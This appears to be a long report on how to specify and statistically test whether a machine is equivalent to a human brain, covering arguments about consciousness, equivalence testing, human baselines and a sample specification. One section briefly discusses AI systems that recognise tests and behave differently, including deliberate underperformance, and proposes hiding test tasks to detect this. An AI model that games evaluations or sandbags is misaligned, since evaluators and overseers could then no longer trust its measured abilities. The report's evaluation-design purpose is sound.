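An unfolded brain would be enormous. If a brain model updates every millisecond, a five-minute conversation takes 300,000 steps, and a strictly feedforward machine needs a fresh set of connections for each one. With 10^14 synapses, it would need 3 × 10^19 connections. Even at one bit per connection, storing them would take almost 4 million TB, thousands of times the 590 TB limit that would exclude a lookup table. A specification with that limit would therefore exclude the unfolded brain too, without mentioning consciousness.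 Testers are unlikely ever to encounter a machine that large, but this doesn't answer the argument, which works equally well for a small implant.

### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects nearly all theories of consciousness, not only IIT. A test of such a theory uses two kinds of data. The theory predicts an experience from internal data i, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter infers an experience from a report r, such as a pressed button. If the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, the theory has failed the test:

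inf(r) ∉ pred(i).

If the unfolded network replaces the looped one, the report stays the same, so the experimenter has to infer the same experience. But the internal data differ, and IIT predicts some experience for the looped network and none for the unfolded one. The inferred experience cannot match both predictions, so at least one must fail.

Kleiner and Hoel make only two assumptions about a theory of consciousness: that it makes at least two incompatible predictions, and that the internal data it uses can change while the reports stay the same. They prove that, if both hold, either the theory is already false or every inference from reports to experience is wrong.

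A theory can avoid this result by basing its predictions on the reports themselves. Suppose a theory predicts that people consciously see a shape exactly when they report seeing it. If a participant in the masking experiment presses "seen", the theory predicts that they saw the shape, and if they press "not seen", it predicts that they didn't. No result could count against the theory, so the experiment can't test it. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that a theory with this strict dependence on reports is either already false or impossible to test.

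Kleiner and Hoel disagree with Doerig and colleagues about global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts. Doerig and colleagues think their own argument doesn't apply to the theory, because broadcasting is a function. They sketch a feedforward network that broadcasts information by copying it from layer to layer, where other parts can read it. Kleiner and Hoel's argument is more general. If the theory depends on internal evidence of broadcasting, someone could substitute a system that gives the same answers without broadcasting anything. If the theory counts whatever a person can report as conscious, it may be impossible to test.

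### Replies to the two arguments

One reply is to test theories only on humans, so that reports from unfolded networks don't count. Kleiner and Hoel object that researchers also learn about consciousness from animals. If an animal behaved as though it were in pain and a theory implied that it felt nothing, that should count against the theory. They add that it may be possible to change a human brain's internal activity, for instance with magnetic stimulation, without changing the person's reports.

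A better reply rejects the fourth premise of the unfolding argument. If brain measurements can be evidence about consciousness, experimenters can distinguish the two networks by looking inside. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blogger's summary of one defence of IIT, says the defenders think it fair to use what scientists know about a human's internal structure when comparing a human with a black box. Researchers could find a measurement that is high when people report experiences and low when they don't, then apply it to machines.

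Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may work as a consciousness meter for humans, but they attribute this to the limited space in the skull. Networks with loops usually need fewer neurons than networks without them, so an alert human brain will have a high Φ whether or not Φ makes it conscious.

Rejecting the premise defeats the unfolding argument as stated, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about the unfolded network. In humans, feedback loops, normal behaviour and living tissue occur together, so a meter calibrated on humans can't show which of them matters in a system that has only some of them. Kleiner and Hoel compare this with temperature, which a physicist can predict from the motion of a gas's molecules and then check with a thermometer. There is no comparable instrument for measuring experience independently of reports and brain measurements.

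Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT undermines its own axioms. These come from what people report about their experience, but if a system's experience could change completely without affecting its reports, those reports are not a reliable guide to experience.

A specification of brain equivalence is still possible despite the two arguments, because a tester can check whether a machine has feedback loops as easily as whether it gives the right answers, and can require either or both. But the arguments show why passing such a test can't settle which theory of consciousness is true.

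### Biological views

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who contributed to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, connects consciousness with staying alive. As Chandaria and colleagues describe his view, the brain constantly predicts bodily states such as heart rate and glucose levels to keep them within safe limits. Feelings are how these predictions seem from the inside, and they help to control the body. On this view, talking like a person would not make a language model conscious, because it has no body to keep alive.

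Other biological views emphasise different features. The biologist Nick Lane traces feeling to the electrical gradients that single cells maintain across their membranes. Milinkovic and Aru argue that processes in the brain, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, are so closely coupled that the computation is inseparable from the material. They allow that a machine not made of carbon might reproduce this style of computation.

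A supporter of such a view can reject Chalmers's first step. If a neuron's metabolism is part of what it contributes, a chip that only sends the same signals has not replaced everything that matters. But the supporter then has to explain why losing this contribution would change the person's experience but none of their judgements about it, which brings back the problem of Joe.

Chandaria and colleagues explain the disagreement with two simulations. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, because a hurricane consists of moving air and water. A simulated calculator really adds, because addition depends only on the logical steps. Functionalists think consciousness is like addition, and supporters of biological views think it is more like a hurricane. John Searle argued that simulating a brain would not produce a mind, but he assumed that consciousness is like the hurricane, so his argument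 can't settle the dispute.

### Which theories each criterion would satisfy

Chandaria and colleagues sort theories by the level of description at which they locate consciousness. They use five levels, from the coarsest to the finest:

- **Behavioural:** what the system does in response to its inputs. Analytic behaviourism belongs here.
- **Computational:** the algorithms it runs. This is the usual home of global workspace theory, and of higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious if the system represents itself as being in that state.
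- **Causal structure:** how its physical parts affect one another. IIT belongs here.
- **Organismic:** how it regulates and maintains itself. Seth's view belongs here.
- **Organism–environment:** how it interacts with its surroundings. Enactivism, which treats experience as something a creature does in its world, belongs here.

Two systems that match at one level also match at every coarser level. For example, systems that run the same algorithm behave the same way, though different algorithms can also produce the same behaviour.

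The next table applies these levels to the criteria for brain equivalence. "Yes" means that a system that meets the criterion would be conscious if theories at that level are right. The entries are inferences from the definitions, and individual theories may differ.

| Criterion met | Behavioural | Computational | Causal structure | Organismic | Organism–environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance | No | No | No | No | No |
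| Indistinguishable conversation | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Indistinguishable behaviour with a robot body | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Similar internal activity | No | Only if it shows the same algorithm | No | No | No |
| Emulation on an ordinary computer | Yes | Yes, with enough detail | No | No | No |
| Emulation in hardware with the brain's causal structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
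| The same hardware in a self-maintaining body that lives in the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on energy or computing power | No | No | No | No | No |

"No" means that the criterion isn't enough, not that the system would be unconscious. A machine that passes as human in conversation may run the right algorithm, but the conversation doesn't establish that it does.

Some theories also require a particular material, such as living cells, or a physical process, such as certain quantum effects. Chandaria and colleagues treat these as extra conditions on a level. Someone who holds such a theory would change a "yes" to "no" for any machine that lacks the required material or process.

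A theory may also belong in more than one column. Doerig and colleagues treat recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain, as a theory of causal structure. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the feedback could be either a step in an algorithm or a physical loop. An emulation on an ordinary computer would satisfy the algorithmic version but not the physical one.

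The same difference affects evidence from current models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported representations in a language model that resemble a global workspace. Someone who accepts global workspace theory as a theory about algorithms has reason to take the model more seriously as a candidate for consciousness. The finding counts for much less if consciousness requires physical feedback, and for almost nothing if it requires a living body. Chandaria and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion from this work that nobody can infer a system's functional organisation directly from its feedforward design.

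### Agnosticism

Someone who doesn't know which level is the right one can still estimate a probability. Chandaria and colleagues combine the possibilities in a weighted average:

P(conscious) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅.

Each w is the probability that consciousness depends on that level, and each p is the probability, given the evidence, that the system has what theories at that level require.

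Suppose two people study the same chatbot and agree that the five values of p are 0.9, 0.4, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. Dana, a computer scientist, gives the levels weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and gets about 34%. Eli, a biologist, uses 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and gets about 6%. They agree about everything they have observed, so testing the chatbot again won't bring their estimates closer unless the results change their minds about the theories.

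Chandaria and colleagues varied both the weights and the interpretation of the evidence, and got an even wider range for current language models, from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They stress that the figures show how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and do not estimate the true probability. The formula also leaves out views on which we could not discover any link between a system's organisation and its experience. If one of those views is right, we could not tell whether a machine is conscious by examining it.

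Their other examples show how much a judgement about consciousness can differ from one about brain equivalence. Using speculative inputs, they give a fly a score of 0.913, mainly because it regulates its own body and moves through the world, but the fly would fail any specification of equivalence to a human brain. A person with complete locked-in syndrome is fully conscious but can't move or speak, and would fail every criterion for behaviour in this report.

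## Writing and running a complete test

### When finding no difference proves nothing

People often claim that two things are equivalent because an experiment failed to find a difference between them. This is a mistake, because a small or careless experiment can easily miss a real difference. Suppose judges can correctly identify a machine 80% of the time. In a test of only four games, there is a 15% chance that they mistake the machine for the human in exactly two, which looks like perfect imitation. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising were it true. With four games, no result is surprising enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

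*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Nearly all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant result. AI researchers often compare results without statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks, and according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparisons.

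Two of the best-known tests for humanlike machines have a pass rule of this kind. One is the San Diego Turing test, reported in Jones and Bergen's preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In it, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt passed among Prolific workers after winning only 32 of 76 games.

The other is the NeuroAI Turing Test, which Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Researchers record several brains responding to the same stimuli and calculate how much each brain differs from the others and from the model. The model passes if a statistical test fails to show that the brain-to-brain and brain-to-model differences come from different distributions, and if a summary such as the median doesn't show that the model is systematically further from the brains than they are from each other.

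With three animals, there are only three animal-to-animal differences and three model-to-animal differences. With so few values, a rank-sum test, which compares their order, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1. So no model could fail that part of the test at the 5% level, however unlike a brain it was. The requirement about the median would catch a gross failure, but it doesn't define how large a difference is acceptable.

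### Two one-sided tests

Unlike an ordinary significance test, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) starts from the hypothesis that the machine is not equivalent. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, such as five percentage points on either side of 50%. The tester then runs one test of the hypothesis that judges pick the machine 45% of the time or less, and another of the hypothesis that they pick it 55% of the time or more. The machine counts as equivalent only if the tests reject both hypotheses. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin.

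An equivalence test and an ordinary test check different things, so their results can combine in four ways. The two examples with thousands of games are invented.

| Share of games the machine won | 90% interval | Detectably different from 50%? | Shown to be within five points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% of 2,000 | 48.7–52.3% | No | Yes |
| 52.5% of 4,000 | 51.2–53.8% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 with persona: 73% of 254 | 68–77% | Yes | No |
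| LLaMa with persona, undergraduates: 45% of 108 | 37–53% | No | No |

LLaMa's result is undetermined because it shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The difference in the 4,000-game example is almost certainly real, but too small to matter under the chosen margin.

The same method works for brain activity. *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* compares a model with neurons in V2, a visual area of the brain. It uses a margin of ±0.25 for the difference between how real neurons compare with each other and how they compare with the model.

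Statistics can't determine how wide a margin should be. *baymedr*, a paper on software for such tests, leaves the choice to experts in the field or to regulators. Whether a result falls inside the margin can also depend on what is compared. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, use a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between two groups' results. Suppose people succeed at a task 90% of the time and a machine 75%. The ratio of success rates is 0.83, inside the margin, but the ratio of failure rates is 2.5, far outside it. The specification therefore has to state whether the test compares successes or failures, and whether it uses ratios or differences.

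For human-level performance, only the lower limit matters, because a machine that beats people has still met the criterion. A single one-sided test is therefore enough, and it needs fewer trials than testing both limits.

### How many trials a claim needs

The power of an equivalence test is the chance that a truly equivalent system passes. Adapted to a percentage, the standard formula that Lakens gives for the number of trials is

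n = p(1 − p) × (z_α + z_β/2)² ÷ δ².

Here p is the true rate and δ is the margin. For a 5% error rate, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β/2 is 1.282. To show that judges pick a machine within five points of 50%, a tester needs

0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 860 independent games.

A margin of ten points needs about 215 games. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the work.

These figures assume that the true rate is exactly 50%. If it is 52%, which is inside the five-point margin, 860 games give the machine only about a 54% chance of passing. With fewer than about 270 games, no result can show equivalence within five points, because even an exact 50% result leaves an interval that is too wide.

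No machine in the San Diego five-minute games came close to that number in either group of participants, and the largest total was 147. LLaMa with the basic prompt won 33 of its 70 games against Prolific workers, but even with a ten-point margin, only an exact 35–35 split would have shown equivalence.

The trials also have to be independent. In *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a program that imitates students' work, 71 people made 852 judgements about whether records of work were real, and 52.8% of the judgements were right. An equivalence test found their ability to tell the difference negligible (p = 0.038). But the test's standard error is what 852 independent judgements would give, although each person made twelve on average. Some people are better judges than others, so answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

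If each person makes m judgements, with a correlation of ρ between them, the number of independent judgements is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the 852 judgements are equivalent to only about 406 independent ones, and the p-value rises to about 0.11. Even a correlation of 0.02 would raise it to just above 0.05. Jones and Bergen's design largely avoids this problem because each judge met a given machine at most once.

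Testing a claim about a way of building machines, rather than about one finished machine, requires several machines. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods, each with two training runs. The observed average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test could not show that the true averages were within 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance of showing this was about 3%. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. Adding test questions doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

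### Small panels and long lists of criteria

The Kurzweil–Kapor wager uses three judges and requires the machine to fool at least two. Suppose a machine is poor enough that each judge has only a 20% chance of being fooled. It still wins two votes with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%.

It has a 28% chance of winning at least one of three such trials. The wager also has a ranking condition, which would stop some of these lucky machines from winning. The voting rule is just as unreliable for good machines, since one that fools each judge half the time would fail half of its trials.

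A panel of 25 judges with a pass mark of nine would do much better. The poor machine would pass about 5% of the time and the good one about 95%. But passing wouldn't establish equivalence, because a machine that fools judges 40% of the time would pass about 73% of the time.

Requiring a system to pass many criteria creates the opposite problem. If there are ten independent criteria and each test has 90% power, an equivalent system passes them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising that to 80% requires almost 98% power on each test. For the imitation game with a five-point margin, that means about 1,550 games instead of 860. The chance of passing every test is higher if strong results on one tend to go with strong results on another.

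However, the tester doesn't need a stricter error rate for each criterion. If a system truly falls outside the margin on one criterion, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all of them. Knopov and Shvai use the same principle within TOST, which requires both one-sided tests to succeed.

Using larger samples is a better way to raise a truly equivalent system's chance of passing than requiring only nine of the ten criteria. The nine-criterion rule would raise that chance to about 74%, but a system with no long-term memory that matches people in everything else would then pass about 39% of the time.

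### Poor human baselines

Every threshold based on human performance depends on which people are tested, and testers often recruit very few. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can build other AI systems, had two people attempt each task. They could use an AI coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8, and the test compared their work with systems that Opus 4.8 had built. This comparison is reasonable for an employer, but it provides little evidence of what a human brain can do without assistance.

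Asking each person more questions can't make up for testing too few people. Suppose people's true scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If two people answer 5,000 questions each, the standard error of the human average is about seven points. If 200 people answer 50 questions each, it is less than one point, although the total number of answers is the same.

Some baselines come from people who took a slightly different test. *CogArena* (2026) takes most of its human scores from published psychology experiments. The paper warns that changing how a task is presented can shift the scores even if behaviour stays the same, so its results are not a comparison with people tested on its own platform.

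A "human" score can also be a statistic that describes no particular person. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people, collected 20 attempts at each problem, and defined human performance as the 80th percentile of those attempts, on the grounds that many low scores came from lack of effort. That may be a fair correction, but when answers are marked only right or wrong, the 80th percentile is a full score if more than a fifth of the attempts succeed.

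The claim that humans can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 needs similar care. *VISTA* (2026) explains that ten people tried each game for the first time, and the organisers kept a game if at least two of them completed every level. The human standard for efficiency on each level comes from players who completed it. These choices suit a test meant to be possible for humans, but they don't show that a typical person can complete every game. *Think Fast* (2026) also used only correct attempts to estimate how long people take, and its participants succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts (67.5%).

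The choice of population can make a threshold easier or harder to meet. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a population that includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline would be easier for AI to match than one limited to healthy, educated adults. Developers can address this by reporting the details recommended in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

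### Leaked questions and undeclared help

A system that has seen the questions in training may remember the answers. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and the system gets all of those right but only 60% of the others, it scores 68%. Keeping the questions private helps, but testers should also write some new ones after the developer has frozen the system. In this example, the system would score 100% on the leaked questions but only 60% on equally hard new ones. Training on one type of question can also inflate a score, so Burnell and colleagues want each ability tested in several formats.

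People taking a test online may get help from a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. It found AI help in only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these cases. This is reassuring for most research, because if help raised a worker's score from 65% to 95%, the group's average would rise by only 0.3 points at that rate.

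A test of brain equivalence may attract more cheating than that. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and most of the tests a specification would need are long and well paid. Researchers also rarely withheld payment. In all 60 decided cases where the instructions clearly banned AI, the worker still got paid. The obvious remedy is to test people in person, without phones.

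The machine may also have undeclared help from people. A tester can run it on computers the tester controls, block or record every outside connection, and check whether its response times change when its developers are asleep. If a developer insists on using its own servers, the tester should report that nobody outside the company could rule out human help.

### Systems that behave differently under test

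A system might recognise a test and behave differently from usual. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, using software that detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only then. An AI system can do this without anyone programming it to. If it learned from many examples of exams, it may work more carefully on anything that looks like one. It might also perform worse on purpose, for instance if training has rewarded it for appearing harmless.

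Testers can hide test tasks among ordinary work and compare the two sets of results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% success, they need about 200 tasks of each kind. The comparison should include people as well, because they also work harder when they know someone is watching. Hiding the test won't work for the imitation game, because the machine has to know that it should pose as a human. There, the specification can only require that every attempt use the same instructions.

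When a test is used to certify equivalence, cheating and taking extra care on tests the system recognises are more serious risks than deliberate underperformance, which can only make a capable system fail. Deliberate underperformance matters more when the test is used to find out whether a system has become dangerous.

### Developers who grade themselves

A developer who chooses the test, the settings and the results to publish can get a pass without faking anything. Suppose a system that is not equivalent has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is about 64%.

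Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information and disclose their financial ties. They also propose stopping companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. The paper is about safety and security claims, but the same conflicts of interest would arise in awarding a valuable label such as "brain-equivalent".

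Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors have to trust the company's claims. The lowest level matches the best of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A certificate issued today would therefore depend partly on trusting the company. It should also expire when the system changes, since they note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

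A specification could also follow the Kurzweil–Kapor wager and give a known sceptic a seat on the committee that sets the detailed rules.

### A model specification

The specification below combines criteria for behaviour, performance, mechanism and energy. The reference population is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, except where a job needs special training. The word "convention" marks a number that someone had to choose because neither physics nor statistics determines it.

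| Criterion | Measure | Threshold | System boundary | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Share of one-hour text games in which a judge picks the machine over a person | 45–55% (convention) | Model, prompt and harness; at most 590 TB of storage (convention); no internet for either side | 1,500 trained judges play one game each and earn a bonus for a correct verdict |
| Range of abilities | Score in each of ten areas of mental ability | At or above the 5th percentile of people in every area (convention) | Same tools for the machine and people | 500 people and the machine answer new, private questions |
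| Long tasks | Success rate on jobs that take a skilled person about ten hours | No more than ten points below skilled people (convention) | Complete system; cheating counts as failure | People and the machine make about 540 attempts each |
| Learning | Improvement over four weeks in an unfamiliar job, and what remains a month later | At least 80% of the average for new employees (convention) | Developers may not adjust the system | Both get the same training and corrections |
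| Physical skill | Success rate on manual tasks | No more than ten points below people (convention) | Machine and people control the same robot | Both get the same practice time |
| Internal activity | How well the system's activity predicts a person's brain activity | At least 90% as well as another person's brain does (convention) | The model's internal states, not the chip's | Testers choose brain regions and stimuli in advance |
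| Structure | Share of one particular brain's neurons that the model represents | At least 90% (convention) | The model, whatever hardware it runs on | Testers count the neurons in that brain |
| Energy | Energy per completed task, divided by the time a person takes | At most 25 W (convention) | All the machine's hardware and cooling; the brain alone for people | Meters record every attempt, including failures |

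The conversation range is centred on 50% because each game has one person and one machine, but the five-point margin is a convention. The energy limit combines a measured 20 W with a 5 W allowance for people with unusually active brains. Because the energy a machine uses is divided by the time a person would take, a powerful computer can pass by working quickly. A machine that draws 700 W and finishes an hour of human work in one minute uses 42,000 J, which averages about 12 W over the hour. Testers should also publish the energy breakdown that Takahashi and Hayashi recommend.

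For every criterion, before testing starts, the tester publishes the plan and the number of attempts allowed, and the developer freezes the system. An independent group runs the tests and publishes every result. Each equivalence test has a 5% error rate and about 97% power, so an equivalent system has roughly a 78% chance of passing all eight tests if the results are independent.

Such a test would be expensive, since the long tasks alone require about 5,400 hours of skilled human work. It makes sense to start with the criteria that are cheapest to test, because one clear failure is enough to show that the system is not equivalent. For example, if the system failed on neuron count, the other seven tests might be unnecessary.

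The certificate should still list each result separately, because few users need all eight. For example, an employer can ignore the results for structure and internal activity, which may be nearly all that a neuroscientist studying an emulation cares about.

### Three candidates and a human control

Nobody has run this specification, so the verdicts below rest on existing evidence. The candidates are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Intel's neuromorphic machine Hala Point, and a computer model of a fruit fly's brain. The fly model has to match flies, so its test uses recordings of behaviour instead of conversation, and its other thresholds also come from flies. The last column describes a typical human adult.

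| Criterion | GPT-6 Astra | Hala Point | Fruit-fly model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, or recorded behaviour | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Met on average |
| Range of abilities | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured beyond feeding and grooming | Met |
| Long tasks | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Met |
| Learning | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Failed | Met |
| Physical skill | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Met |
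| Internal activity | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured for the whole brain | Met |
| Structure | Failed | Failed | Borderline | Met |
| Energy | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Failed | Met |

GPT-6 Astra fails on structure because it doesn't represent the neurons of any particular brain. That failure is enough to deny it the full label, but an employer would learn nothing from it. For the criteria an employer would care about, the best evidence comes from other models. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games, which is outside the permitted range, though there were too few games to be sure. It also scored zero for long-term memory storage. If Astra has the same weakness, it would fail on range of abilities and probably on learning.

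The verdict on long tasks depends on how often skilled people succeed at the same tasks under the same conditions, which nobody has measured. The curve fitted to Claude Mythos Preview's time horizons implies a success rate of about 60% on ten-hour tasks, if its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours. A machine at 60% would be inside the ten-point margin if people succeed at 65% of the tasks, but far outside it if they succeed at 90%. The developer would also have to declare its harness in advance, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

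Hala Point is a computer, so its behaviour can be tested only after someone loads a model, and the results would apply to the machine and the model together. If each of its artificial neurons represents at most one real neuron, it fails on structure whatever model it runs, because its 1.15 billion neurons could cover only 1.3% of those in a human brain. Reaching 90% would take about 68 machines. At full power they would use about 177 kW, which is roughly 7,000 times the limit if they run for as long as a person takes.

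The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 is the strongest candidate for an emulation of a whole adult brain. It uses a wiring diagram with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. When the researchers stimulated the model's taste neurons, it predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help to start feeding, and experiments on living flies supported these predictions. The adult fly brain has roughly 139,000 neurons, so the model is very close to the 90% limit, and whether it passes depends on which cells the testers count.

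The published model fails on learning because its connections don't change with experience, whereas real flies can learn to avoid a smell. It also fails on energy, since any ordinary computer uses far more energy than a whole fly. Its successes with feeding, and similar ones with grooming, are good evidence about those circuits, but they don't show how well the model would predict activity across a fly's brain, compared with predictions based on another fly's activity.

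Feather and colleagues report that, on this kind of comparison, the best brain models for monkey visual cortex reach about 90% of the agreement between one animal and another. Models do much worse in part of the frontal cortex. With a threshold of 90%, a small adjustment to the convention could change the verdict on the visual models, while the frontal models would clearly fail.

Testers also have to decide whether an emulation should match a particular individual or a typical member of its species. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) define fidelity as how well a model's behaviour matches either the original individual or a standardised brain, and suggest measuring it with tests of many different skills. Researchers had to cut the fly's brain into thin slices to map its wiring, so nobody can now test how that fly behaves.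 Testers can compare the model with other flies, but to check for individual habits they would have to record an animal's behaviour before mapping its brain.

The human control shows that parts of the specification are too strict. Nobody has measured how much individual win rates vary in games between two people. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, only 38% of people would fall between 45% and 55%. If the ten abilities were independent of each other, about 60% of people would meet the floor for all of them. If ability scores were also independent of win rates in conversation, about 23% would pass both criteria.

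One remedy is to replace the fixed range for conversation with the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of human witnesses, and to lower the floor for each ability to the 1st percentile. About 89% of people would then pass both criteria under the same assumptions. But a lower floor needs a much larger human sample, because only about five in 500 people score below the 1st percentile, and a few unusual results could move the threshold. Testers would need 2,500 people to have 25 below the new floor, as there were below the original one.
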